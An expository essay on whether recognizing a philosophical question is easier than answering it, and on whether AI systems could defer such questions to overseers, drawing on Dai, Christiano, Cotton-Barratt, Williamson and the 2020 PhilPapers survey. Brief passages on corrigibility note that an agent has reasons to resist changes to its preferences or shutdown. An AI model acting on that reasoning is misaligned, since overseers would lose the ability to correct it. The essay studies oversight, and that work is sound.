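# Whether Recognizing a Philosophical Question Is Easier Than Answering It

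## The claim and the dispute over it

An AI system that acts for people will sometimes make decisions that depend on philosophical questions. A program that negotiates contracts may have to implicitly take a side on what makes a choice rational, and one that divides a charity's money may have to weigh a hen's suffering against a person's. Philosophers have long argued over such questions without agreeing, and nobody knows how to build a machine that would answer them correctly. Some researchers therefore suggest that the system need not be good at philosophy, as long as it notices when a decision depends on a philosophical question and hands that question to people.

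That hope rests on "the asymmetry," the claim that recognizing a philosophical question takes much less competence than answering it. *Recognizing* a question means noticing that a decision depends on it. *Answering* it means settling it, giving defensible probabilities to the rival answers, or finding an act that is acceptable under all of them.

If recognizing a philosophical question is easier than answering it, an AI system can be safe on philosophical matters before it is good at philosophy, and its developers can leave the hardest part for later. If it isn't easier, a system with excellent engineering skills and poor philosophical judgment will make philosophical mistakes that nobody recognizes as philosophical. These are worse than ordinary mistakes in one respect, because people have no reason to revisit an answer they never noticed.

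### What makes a question philosophical

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and decision theory, offers a usable definition of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He describes it as what people do with confusing questions, or with questions for which they have no other established method. He contrasts it with mathematics, where a dispute about a theorem ends when somebody produces a proof and others check it. In philosophy, an argument meets a counterargument, then a further reply, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle the question. A person can spend a whole life on one such question and still not be entitled to much confidence in an answer.

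On this definition, "philosophical" describes the state of our methods more than a subject. Physics was part of philosophy until people learned how to study it. Not everyone accepts this view. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that philosophy is itself a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from each other. The plan to hand questions over doesn't require settling this dispute, because it needs only the narrower notion of a *contested question*, one that informed people still disagree about and that no agreed method settles.

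A *hidden commitment* is an answer to a contested question that a plan takes for granted without stating it. *Deferral* means passing a question to someone else instead of acting on one's own answer. The *overseer* is the person or body to whom an AI system defers, such as a user, a company, or a hospital's ethics committee. Deferral doesn't settle the question, and the overseer may know no more than the system does, but the overseer can take time, ask others, or choose a course that keeps options open.

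### Three decisions with philosophy in them

The first example is a purchasing agent, a program that buys parts for a manufacturer. One supplier has studied the agent's past dealings and predicts its choices correctly nine times in ten. The supplier offers a sealed lot, plus an optional rebate of $1,000. It packed premium parts worth an extra $100,000 if it predicted that the agent would decline the rebate, and ordinary parts if it predicted that the agent would claim it. The lot is already on the dock when the agent chooses. What should the agent's policy be?

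This is a commercial version of Newcomb's problem, which has divided philosophers for more than half a century. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. Let *q* be the probability that the lot holds premium parts. Claiming is worth 100,000*q* + 1,000 dollars and declining is worth 100,000*q*, so claiming is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what one should expect on learning that one had performed them, so *q* differs between the two acts. Declining is then worth 0.9 × 100,000, or $90,000, and claiming is worth 0.1 × 100,000 + 1,000, or $11,000. With these sums, declining comes out ahead if the supplier's predictions are more than 50.5 percent accurate. Functional decision theory, a newer rival, also favors declining, but because the forecast and the choice depend on the same decision procedure.

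The two theories conflict less when the agent sets a policy than when it makes a single purchase. If the supplier will base its forecast on a policy the agent has already adopted, a causal theorist will also adopt a policy of declining, because the policy then causes the better lot. The theories still recommend different choices when the supplier has already made its forecast. A profit-maximizing routine that treats the contents of the lot as fixed follows causal theory, though its programmers may never have heard of the dispute.

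The second case is a grant-maker who ranks projects for hens and for people on one scale. Suppose that $10,000 buys either 20,000 hen-years outside a cage or 100 years of healthy human life, and let *w* be the value of one such hen-year as a fraction of one healthy human year. The hen project ranks first when 20,000*w* exceeds 100, or when *w* is above 0.005. The ranking therefore depends on *w*, and no one can look up its value. Some philosophers hold that equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it, so that *w* depends on how much a hen can suffer (itself an open question about consciousness). Others hold that a person's interests count for more than a hen's even when the interests are equally strong, because persons have a higher moral status. Still others reject the single scale, on the ground that what we owe to people cannot be traded against animal welfare at any rate. A grant-maker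 who leaves hens out of the ranking still takes a position, because the omission sets *w* to zero.

In the third case, a woman signs an advance directive, a document in which a person states which treatments she would refuse if she lost the ability to decide. Hers refuses life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia and does not remember the document. She enjoys her days, shows every sign of wanting to go on living, and has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure. Should the hospital apply the directive?

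The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the directive should be followed. He distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her interest in her life as a whole going the way she judges it should, and he held that the competent woman's judgment about the second keeps its authority after she can no longer make such judgments. The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She gave priority to the patient's current interests, and she questioned Dworkin's assumption that the signer and the patient are the same person in the sense that would give the signer's wishes authority, since so little memory and character may connect them. A records system can apply Dworkin's view without mentioning personal identity, by checking only whether the directive is valid and covers pneumonia, and a ward can likewise apply Dresser's by going by what the patient seems to want today.

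### The employee who is bad at philosophy

A good short version of the dispute comes from a March 2016 thread on the forum LessWrong, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Readers were discussing the ongoing match between DeepMind's Go program and the Go champion when the conversation turned to a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for AI that stays under its users' control. Christiano asked readers to imagine an employee who is terrible at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than his employer. He thought such an employee would still understand how to defer to the employer on philosophical questions.

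Dai replied with the central question: "how does he even recognize philosophical problems as problems" that he should bring to his employer? Most people, he said, have little idea that they should be confused about ethics, decision theory or the theory of knowledge. He granted that it might be fairly easy to teach an AI the problems philosophers already discuss, but he worried about those nobody has identified yet.

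Christiano replied by asking whether Dai reacts this way when he imagines delegating his affairs to an employee today. He also asked whether Dai believes that brilliant employees who lack philosophical understanding are causing great damage now, or only that philosophical decisions will matter more in the future.

Firms and hospitals seem to manage with people who have never heard of Newcomb's problem, but this is weak evidence that philosophical blindness is harmless, because nobody records the harm from an unnoticed philosophical assumption as a loss. Competent people designed and ran battery-cage egg farms for decades. If equal suffering counts equally, and hens suffer much in cages, those people did great damage of exactly the kind Dai had in mind, and hardly any of them thought to raise the question with their superiors. If hens count for almost nothing, they did little damage. So the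 apparent success of ordinary delegation can't show that philosophical blindness is harmless unless we first answer some of the philosophical questions.

Christiano and Dai were also describing different abilities. Christiano's employee knows how to defer, while Dai was asking whether the employee would know when to. A well-meaning employee can know exactly how to defer and still routinely fail to recognize when he should.

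Dai replied to the point about present-day employees that AI raises the stakes, both in decisions about designing and improving AI systems and in bargaining, where a wrong move might make him lose control. Christiano agreed that the stakes might rise but doubted that the result would be a loss of control. He had not thought of bargaining as a competitive advantage before, and had assumed that bad philosophy there would lose no more than the difference between a good bargaining scheme and a weaker one. Dai's example made him want to think further, though he still did not feel that the loss was big. He could not see how a philosophical error would make people lose control unless a philosophical argument persuaded them to give it up, and he thought that a simple notion of "remaining in control" would be enough for practical purposes. In the purchasing case, the firm with the wrong decision theory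 misses out on a $100,000 lot but still owns the agent and can rewrite its policy.

That reply limits the damage from errors that people can later correct, but it does much less for the other two cases. Revising a policy later does not help a patient who has already died of pneumonia under an old directive.

### Five routes, and the one that needs the asymmetry most

Three years later Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, set the dispute in a larger frame. A good long-term future, he argued, seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for us. He could name five ways in which AI might nevertheless turn out well:

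1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding in.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do the philosophy.
4. People coordinate to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before they settle space, and spend thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection".
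5. AIs stay *corrigible* to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of resources until they have solved the problems. Meanwhile the lack of philosophical knowledge causes no disaster.

*Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) explains "corrigible" as a technical term for an AI that is willing to let its creator modify its preferences. It adds that researchers expected this property to be desirable but unnatural. An agent ordinarily has a reason to protect its preferences, because if they change, it will no longer pursue what it wants now.

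The fifth route depends most on the asymmetry, because of its last condition. The AI keeps acting while philosophical questions remain unanswered, so its users can guard against philosophical mistakes in that period only if it brings them the decisions where such mistakes could occur. The first three routes give the AI philosophical answers or the ability to find them. The fourth gives people time, though they would still have to decide which questions to spend it on and reach the halt without a disaster.

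Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then preparing an opinion on Dai's argument for a newsletter, was most optimistic about the fifth route. He expected it to "just work" if alignment were solved and enough overseers cared about these questions, because the overseers would then sort them out. He said that he was very uncertain and that this looked like a question more about humans than about AI. However, even overseers who care can address only the questions that reach them, and whether a question reaches them depends partly on the AI.

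Dai objected that the AI's queries might corrupt the overseer's values. He and Shah then found a deeper disagreement. Shah asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI could not work on metaphilosophy together, which he thought should be easier than working on it now without an AI. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much. Shah called this a definite crux for him. He expected AI, like humans, to be better at technology than at philosophy, but guessed that the gap might even shrink, based on intuitions he called fragile and probably wrong. Dai thought developers might well widen the gap by investing in the technical abilities that customers pay for.

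### The hope and the doubt today

The fifth route still has defenders. In a discussion with Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher who had moved to full-time work on AI safety said that an aligned AI would likely be a corrigible assistant without philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. Asked about a problem, it would lay out the possible positions, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. He thought this could speed philosophy up enormously, because human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of such a debate.

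An assistant that wants to impose no views still has to act, even when nobody has asked it a philosophical question. For example, a purchasing agent with no opinion about decision theory must either claim or decline a rebate, unless it stops and tells its owner that the choice raises a philosophical question. It can do that only if it has noticed the question.

Others have taken the idea further. An AI researcher told Robert Wiblin in an interview that developers should train AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values alongside it, because other goals give a system reasons to resist shutdown. Mark Xu, in a reply collected on the LessWrong page *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, described a "vague plan" to defer all philosophically confusing questions, as far as possible, to the long reflection, and meanwhile to use AI in ways that keep future options open.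 Xu's plan requires someone to sort the confusing questions from the rest now. A system without moral values might find that harder, since people often notice a moral question because something about it bothers them.

Dai has not become more hopeful. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he considers it likely that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, people will fail to reduce at least one risk other than AI takeover to an acceptable level. One of his examples is the welfare of AI systems, since it may depend on understanding consciousness. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that were online by April 2026, he wrote that such problems seem to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. When he spoke to the research group Forethought in June 2026, one question was whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must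 lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

His recent argument no longer rests on recognition alone. He says he often thinks about an otherwise well-aligned and very capable AI that, in the middle of a fast transition, has to make decisions about alliances, bargaining, changes to its own design and the treatment of other AIs. The AI may know that these decisions involve philosophy, but it cannot simply ask its user, who may also be bad at philosophy, and it cannot reliably predict what the user would conclude after long thought. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* makes the related argument that, because humans are rather weak at philosophy and strategy, a corrigible AI would often accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters.

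Those objections would hold even if someone proved that recognizing a philosophical question is easier than answering it. A hospital's software might flag every directive that raises a question of personal identity, and the committee that receives the flags might still decide badly or in a hurry. But the committee cannot decide questions it never receives, and Dai and Christiano did not settle whether a system that is bad at philosophy would flag them.

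## What counts as recognizing and what counts as answering

Dai and Christiano could disagree about the employee who is bad at philosophy partly because "recognizing a question" can mean several things. An analyst has recognized something if she feels uneasy about a ranking, but also if she can name the dispute, list the main positions and point to the spreadsheet cell where the ranking relies on one of them. Answering a question can likewise mean establishing which view is right or merely finding an act that isn't wrong on any of the views. Whether recognizing is easier than answering therefore depends on which recognizing task we compare with which answering task.

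"Recognize" can also mean judging that a piece of philosophy is good, which is easy to confuse with noticing a philosophical question. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a blogger writing as Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can generally recognize good philosophy at a higher level than they can produce it, so it is easier to know that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. That may well be true, but someone who admires Parfit's argument already has the argument in front of them. A grant-maker with a spreadsheet has only numbers to add up, and she has to notice that there is something to argue about.

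### Five recognizing tasks

Recognizing covers five tasks, which get harder in roughly this order:

1. *Sensing* that the facts and the instructions do not settle the decision.
2. *Matching* the decision to a listed question, meaning a philosophical question that people have already named and discussed, such as Newcomb's problem.
3. *Stating the rivals*, meaning the main answers that informed people give.
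4. *Showing the assumption*, meaning which of those answers the current plan takes for granted.
5. *Judging importance*, meaning deciding whether enough depends on the question to defer it.

The grant-maker's choice between hens and people shows what each task involves. Her $10,000 can buy either 20,000 hen-years outside a cage or, through a clinic, 100 healthy human years. The hen project ranks first if *w*, the value of one of those hen-years relative to a healthy human year, is above 0.005.

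Floridi's *What Is a Philosophical Question?* (2013) offers a usable test for recognizing philosophical questions. Floridi holds that they stay open to informed, rational and honest disagreement even after all the relevant observations and calculations are in. So we can recognize one by checking whether it is still reasonable to ask it again after getting any amount of that information. If Alice asks how many people are coming to the party and Bob tells her eight, she has no reason to ask again. If Bob asks why they are holding a party on Saturday at all, he can reasonably reply "yes, but why?" no matter how many facts he is given. Similarly, a grant-maker can learn how many hens one project will free from cages and how many patients another will treat, and still reasonably ask which project should come first.

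Disagreement alone is a poor sign that a question is philosophical. Informed people disagree about whether there will be a financial crisis next year, but only because they lack facts they will have by the end of next year.

Floridi's test also counts too many questions as philosophical. He considers the objection that it would include what to wear to the party, and he accepts this result. He says such questions are philosophical in the same uninteresting sense in which "2 + 2 = 4?" is mathematical. He reserves "ultimate" for questions whose answers influence many other answers. A system that flagged every question that passes his basic test would interrupt its overseer with trivial ones.

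Another weakness is that somebody has to apply the test. Dai observed in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that people sometimes notice when a case is unlike those they have learned from, and feel confused instead of answering confidently. A reader suggested a statistical version of this. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times is nearly certain that it always will. A single tail makes their beliefs more spread out, and the confusion prompts them to explore before betting again. But this depends on a surprise, and a grant-maker whose predecessors never put hens on the list does not get one, because her totals add up as they did last year.

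Matching mostly takes reading. Once the grant-maker senses a problem, she can search for work on comparing the welfare of different species and find that philosophers have written a great deal about it. To state the rival views, she would list equal weight for equal suffering, a higher moral status for persons, and the rejection of any single scale. But this list leaves out disagreements within each view. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments, and points out that the verdict can depend both on the value system and on how its concepts are refined. For example, two people who both count equal suffering equally may still disagree about whether a caged hen that shows no distress is suffering.

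Showing the assumption can be almost mechanical. If the spreadsheet has a cell for *w*, the grant-maker changes it from 0.004 to 0.006 and sees the hen project move into first place. It is much harder without such a cell, because she has to notice that a number is missing before she can vary it. A spreadsheet that ranks projects by the number of beneficiaries, for example, implicitly uses an extreme weight, because it counts each hen as a person.

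Judging importance is harder still. If *w* is 0.02, the hen project is worth 400 healthy human years, and funding the clinic instead would lose 300. If *w* is 0.002, the hen project is worth 40, and funding it would lose 60. She cannot say how bad a mistake would be without some view about *w*, the value in dispute.

### Three answering tasks

*Settling* the question would mean establishing the value of *w*, or establishing that there is no such value. If settling also requires ending all reasonable disagreement, then on Floridi's account nobody can do it, so every recognizing task is easier. The asymmetry is then true, but it doesn't show how much competence recognizing takes. A more modest standard requires only the right answer, reached for good reasons, even if others still dissent. Bentham's Bulldog claims to have met this standard for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters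 wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of any earlier waking. The blogger says that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of one third. Others are just as sure that the answer is one half, so someone who settles a question in this modest sense may be unable to show that they did.

*Weighting* means giving defensible probabilities to the rival answers. It brings in another dispute, over which unit to use. Suppose the grant-maker thinks that *w* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.002. Its average is 0.011, so the hen project is worth 220 healthy human years on average, against the clinic's 100. If she does the same sum in hen-years, a healthy human year is worth 50 hen-years if *w* is 0.02 and 500 if *w* is 0.002, which averages 275. The clinic's 100 years are then worth 27,500 hen-years, against the hen project's 20,000, so the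 clinic comes out ahead even though only the unit has changed. She needs a philosophical reason to choose between the units, and people who reject a single scale would deny that there is any *w* to average.

*Finding an acceptable act* means finding one that is acceptable under every rival answer. With only two projects there may be no such act. But suppose that a third charity, which controls disease on poultry farms, would produce 25,000 hen-years and 120 healthy human years for the same $10,000. It does more for hens than the hen project and more for people than the clinic, so it ranks first at any *w* from zero upward. People who reject the single scale can accept it as well. (Someone who thinks that no charity should help poultry farming at all might still object.)

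Five recognizing tasks and three answering tasks give fifteen possible comparisons, and recognizing is easier in only some of them. Matching the hens decision to a listed question is plainly easier than settling that question. A student who has taken one course in ethics can do the matching, but no one has established *w* to general satisfaction in any sense. But when the third charity is available, stating the rival positions is harder than finding an acceptable act. An accountant who has never heard of moral status will choose the third charity by comparing two columns, though he could not describe any position in the dispute.

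The accountant's ignorance does no harm here because he still ends up with a good act. But his method works only when some project is better on both counts. Without the third charity, he would choose between hens and people without noticing that he had taken a side, and finding an acceptable act might be impossible. So which task is easier depends on the options as well as the tasks.

### What "easier" has to mean

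"Easier" could mean three things here. Recognizing a philosophical question might require less competence than answering it with the same reliability. A person who attempts both might make fewer errors in recognizing than in answering. Or recognizing might take less time.

The plan to hand questions over needs the first of these, because it is meant to let a system with poor philosophical judgment reliably hand over the right decisions. Making fewer errors in recognizing than in answering, at equal competence, is not enough. Suppose a system recognizes 90 percent of the decisions that rest on a contested question and answers only 60 percent of them defensibly. If it faces 1,000 such decisions in a year, it fails to flag 100 of them, and each of these is a *miss*. If the overseer can tolerate at most ten misses a year, the system has to recognize 99 percent, which might take more competence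 than answering 60 percent defensibly.

"A given reliability" has to limit *false alarms* as well as misses, because a system that flags everything never misses and needs no competence. A false alarm is a decision that the system flags although nothing important depends on a contested question. The minimum competence is then the least a system needs to keep misses rare without flagging more decisions than its overseer can review.

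Even if each recognizing task is easier than answering, recognizing as a whole might not be, because answering succeeds if any one of its three tasks succeeds, whereas good recognizing may require several tasks together. A system that gets each of the five recognizing tasks right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 77 percent of the time. If the overseer lets the system report only that nothing in its instructions determines how to rank hens against people, the overseer can do the matching and state the rivals. The system would then need only sensing and judging importance, and at 95 percent each it would get both right about 90 percent of the time.

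Time is the most natural measure of difficulty but the least relevant to the plan. Floridi borrows from computer science the idea of studying problems by the resources needed to solve them, such as the number of steps, and Dai likewise suggested measuring the difficulty of human problems by how long a particular person or civilization would need. By this measure, recognizing is often much easier. A philosopher might match the hens case to a listed question in a minute and then spend a career on *w*. But the plan needs a recognizer that doesn't often miss questions, and it can be a slow one wherever the decision can wait. Recognizing can also take longer than answering when nobody has raised the question. A foundation might leave hens off its list for twenty years and then, after a visitor asks why, draw up a reasonable range for *w* in a week.

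### Answering without recognizing, and the reverse

People can recognize a philosophical question without being able to answer it, and can answer one without recognizing it as philosophical. So competence is not the single quantity it has seemed to be so far, and recognizing is not just a step toward answering. If it were, anyone who could answer a philosophical question could also recognize one.

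Williamson (2025) argues in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* that someone who lacks the category of philosophy can still do philosophy. They might classify their work as science, literature, wisdom or just thought, but we, who have the category, may still see that their questions and their ways of answering them are philosophical. They might be unable to do metaphilosophy, meaning philosophical reflection on philosophy itself. The category has also changed over time, since people called physics "natural philosophy" until the eighteenth century.

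This is only partly a case of answering without recognizing. A person without the category can't identify her question as philosophical and may not know where to find the literature on it, but she might still sense that the facts leave it open and argue well against a rival answer. This matters for instructing AI systems, because a system must have the category and apply it correctly to follow an instruction to defer all philosophical questions, but not to follow an instruction to defer whenever the facts and its instructions don't settle an important choice.

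Even skilled people who have the category can overlook what their own work takes for granted. Williamson's examples include the logical empiricists, whose Verification Principle held that every cognitively meaningful statement is either a tautology or open to empirical verification. Critics soon pointed out that the principle is neither, which makes it meaningless by its own standard. The logical empiricists were answering a hard question about meaning while relying on a sentence that their answer made meaningless. Williamson remarks that philosophers are usually conscious of what they are doing, but that this does not make its nature transparent to them.

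The reverse case, recognizing without answering, is more familiar. Williamson's *Past the Linguistic Turn?* gives an unusually clear example, in which Mars once had plenty of water, which evaporated very gradually until Mars was clearly dry. For a long period in between, Mars was neither clearly dry nor clearly not dry, and even an exact count of its water molecules would not have decided the matter. Williamson then asks, "Was Mars always either dry or not dry?"

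This looks like a question about the history of a planet, and Williamson insists that, taken at face value, it is about Mars. But answering it means taking a position on vagueness and on the laws of logic:

- In classical logic, everything is either so or not so, and the answer is yes. This is Williamson's own view.
- A flat no implies that at some time Mars was neither dry nor not dry. That amounts to saying that it was both not dry and not not dry, which is a contradiction.
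- Intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, allows one to deny the general claim without denying it for any particular time. Williamson argues that the contradiction returns as soon as one admits a clear borderline case.
- Three-valued logic adds the value "indefinite" to true and false. At a borderline time "Mars is dry" is indefinite, so "Mars is not dry" is indefinite too, and so is "Mars is dry or not dry." The answer to the question is then "indefinite."
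- Fuzzy logic replaces the three values with degrees of truth from 0 to 1, and an "or" sentence gets the higher of its parts' degrees. If "dry" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "dry or not dry." The answer is again "indefinite."

Williamson notes that competent speakers of English may be quite unsure which of these is right. Many will still see that something odd is going on, so they can sense the question without being able to answer it or agreeing on what sort of question it is. The blog post *Comments on The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2008) replies to a later version of his argument by suggesting that the question may be implicitly about language after all, since each of the philosophical answers belongs to a language with a formal logic that English does not have.

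The example also shows why a system can't recognize philosophical questions by their vocabulary. Williamson's question contains no technical terms. He compares it with "Was Mars always either uninhabited or not dry?", which uses similar words but is an ordinary question about the planet's history. The wording of his original question isn't enough to make it philosophical either. If Mars had never had any liquid, it would always have been dry, and the answer would be a boring yes.

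If the hen project bought 90 hen-years out of a cage instead of 20,000, it would do more good than the clinic only if each one were worth more than a healthy human year. Hardly anyone thinks so, and a system that flagged the decision because its description contained the words "hen" and "human" would be flagging it wrongly. To recognize the question, the system has to work out what the decision depends on, which takes arithmetic and knowledge of the facts as well as philosophy.

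Because a system can be good at answering philosophical questions without being good at recognizing them, its score on answering doesn't measure how well it recognizes them. A test of recognition also has to avoid prompting the system to look for a philosophical question. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is writing in his own name, separates the capability to do good philosophy from the disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to get the capability by default eventually, and is more concerned about the disposition. A language model might write a competent essay on the moral weight of hens when asked, then rank the grant-maker's projects for the next user without mentioning the issue. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might often "just ask us" when they are unsure about a philosophical issue, but a system will do this only if it has become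 unsure.

### Weak and strong philosophical competence

A discussion of AI safety helps to distinguish the kinds of competence that different recognizing tasks need. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, which is about how much people must invest to stay safe as AI grows more powerful, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expected AI to acquire some sort of philosophical competence before it came close to strong superintelligence. A commenter, Will Aldred, doubted this. Assuming that developers succeed in making AI try to do what its users want, he put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40 percent. By "competent" he meant roughly that it would not cause an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence.

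Cotton-Barratt replied that he had meant something narrower. *Weak philosophical competence* is competence at reasoning about complex questions that ultimately have empirical answers, but that nobody can test yet and where a clear framework may improve predictions. *Strong philosophical competence* is competence at all philosophical questions, including those, such as metaethics, that seem to have no empirical grounding. He expected systems to develop the weak kind because it is useful for many tasks and because developers can select for it. They can set up toy problems with known answers, have a system reason through them philosophically, and see which training methods work best. He made no such claim about the strong kind. He thought he might be a little more optimistic than Aldred that it would follow from the weak kind, but he was still "pretty worried" that it would not.

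Aldred pointed out that high-energy physics and consciousness science both fit the definition of weak competence. He said a system could be superhuman at both and still do things that an informed version of its user would regard as terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training could make a system excellent in one field without giving it weak competence in general. But if a system did well in several such fields that it had not trained on, he would expect it to have weak competence in general.

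The hens case needs both kinds. There may be an empirical answer to how much a caged hen suffers, though nobody can reach it yet. But experiments do not seem able to decide whether a hen's suffering counts as much as an equal amount of a person's. Someone who wants to give *w* a defensible value needs strong competence for at least the second question.

Most of the recognizing tasks need less. Matching calls only for weak competence, and perhaps not even that, because one can look up whether philosophers have discussed a question. Stating the rival answers to a listed question is similar, since it means reporting what informed people think. The result of showing the assumption can also be checked. When the grant-maker changes *w* and the order of the projects flips, she has shown that the ranking depends on *w*, whatever the truth about hens.

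Sensing is a mixed case. Developers can include an undefined value in a decision and test whether a system notices that it is undefined, so they can train for sensing in the way Cotton-Barratt describes. Outside such tests, though, a system may have to judge whether more facts would settle a question, and that judgment can itself be philosophical. For example, people who think consciousness is a scientific problem like any other will expect research to determine how much a hen suffers, while others think no amount of research on hens could.

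Judging importance requires some strong competence whenever how bad a mistake would be depends on which rival answer is correct. The grant-maker judges that the hens question matters enough to defer, but she can't check that judgment against any outcome, because no later event will reveal *w*.

How much this matters depends on whether weak competence grows into strong competence. Williamson's view that philosophy differs little from other kinds of inquiry gives some reason to think it might. If he is right, a system that reasons well about untestable questions in physics already has much of what it needs for ethics. But even if the skills are similar, ethical reasoning may be harder to train because feedback is harder to get in ethics than in physics.

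Stating the rival positions is also a different task when the question is unlisted, because there is no literature to report. The system has to think of the positions itself and judge which deserve to be taken seriously. Test problems help little with this, since developers can only write them for questions they have thought of. Dai made a related point when a reader proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against human reasoning and each other. He replied that the models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without anyone finding out, because nobody has yet realized that those classes exist.

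## Why recognizing might take less competence

In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Christiano gave no argument for thinking that an employee who is terrible at philosophy would still know how to defer. But there is a good argument for the asymmetry:

1. People have already named most of the philosophical questions that matter for decisions, and informed people disagree about them in public.
2. To show that a decision depends on one of these questions, it is enough to name two serious theories that recommend different acts.
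3. Answering the question requires a reason to prefer one theory to the other, and experts have looked for such reasons for a long time without converging.
4. Deferring without need costs less than acting on a wrong answer.

If all four premises are true, a system can be competent to defer on a philosophical question before it is competent to answer it. Suppose the purchasing agent's developers give it a catalog of philosophical disputes that includes Newcomb's problem. When the supplier offers the rebate, the agent notices the resemblance, works out that causal and evidential decision theory recommend different acts, and asks its owner what to do. It can do all this without knowing which theory is right. If the resemblance turns out to be superficial, the owner has lost a few minutes.

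Only parts of this argument come from published writers. Dai concedes that an AI might easily learn the problems philosophers already discuss, but this leaves open whether those include most of the important ones. The philosopher who told Dai that an aligned AI would be a corrigible assistant gave some reason to think they do, pointing out that academics already discuss a fair number of the problems on Dai's list of philosophical problems relevant to AI alignment, such as the standard debates in decision theory, ethics in an infinite universe, and the nature of normativity. Many people, including Dai, hold that experts have not converged. The premise about naming two serious theories, the premise about downsides, and the inference from all four premises are reconstructions, although Xu's plan to defer confusing questions while keeping options open seems to assume that deferring has few downsides.

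### How philosophers answered in 2020

The best evidence that experts have not converged is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online in October and November of that year. They invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. Most of those invited were regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the rest worked in other countries and had published in English. Everyone received the same 40 main questions and at least ten more, drawn at random from another 60. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, endorse several answers, or choose a reply such as "agnostic" or "there is no fact of the matter."

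Three of the main questions bear on the purchasing agent, the advance directive and the hens. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. Taking only the closed box corresponds to declining the rebate, and taking both corresponds to claiming it.

The question about personal identity had three views to choose from. On the biological view, a person survives as long as the same living organism does. On the psychological view, survival depends on continuity of things like memory and character. On the further-fact view, identity is something beyond both.

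The ethics question asked whether it is permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat animals, and whether it is permissible to eat animal products. Omnivorism permits both, vegetarianism permits only the products, and veganism permits neither. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives these figures:

| Question | Accept or lean toward | Other | Gave an answer | Skipped, or not familiar enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
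| Newcomb's problem | One box 31%, two boxes 39% | 31% | 1,071 | 714 |
| Personal identity | Biological 19%, psychological 44%, further-fact 15% | 32% | 1,615 | 170 |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism 48%, vegetarianism 26%, veganism 18% | 13% | 1,764 | 21 |

"Other" includes everyone who did not endorse exactly one of the listed answers. People who endorsed two answers are therefore counted more than once, so the rows can add up to more than 100 percent.

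If one of the two acts in Newcomb's problem is right, at most 39 percent of the philosophers who answered the question chose it. If one of the three views of personal identity is right, at most 44 percent endorsed it. A system that matches these professional philosophers would still probably be wrong on these questions. But any of the respondents could see from the results that the questions are contested.

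The survey's response rate was 23 percent, so its results could be biased. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to respond, and women were less likely than men. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialty and gender, the shares for Newcomb's problem changed by about two percentage points at most, and those for personal identity by less than one. They could not correct for traits they had no records of, such as how much a person likes taking sides. But if philosophers did agree on these questions, only a very large bias could have produced these results.

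Philosophers don't seem to be moving toward agreement either. Thirty of the questions had appeared in a similar survey in 2009. Across comparable departments, the largest swing toward or away from any answer over the eleven years was 7.5 points, and neither Newcomb's problem nor personal identity had one of the ten largest swings. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points.

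The philosopher who defended corrigible assistants gave some reasons why recognizing a philosophical question might take less competence than answering it when he explained why he had chosen not to work on such questions. He said that understanding one of them well requires reading and thinking hard about at least ten papers, and probably many more. A serious attempt at an answer requires a book, and its author will probably still not be confident in the answer. In population ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people) and decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication, so philosophers have to choose which implication to accept, and they choose differently.

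One survey result looks like the convergence the argument denies. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, breaks the answers down by specialty. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered the question about Newcomb's problem, 73 percent favored two boxes and 21 percent favored one. Perhaps the people who have thought hardest about the problem have mostly solved it, and philosophers in general are evenly split only because most of them haven't studied it enough.

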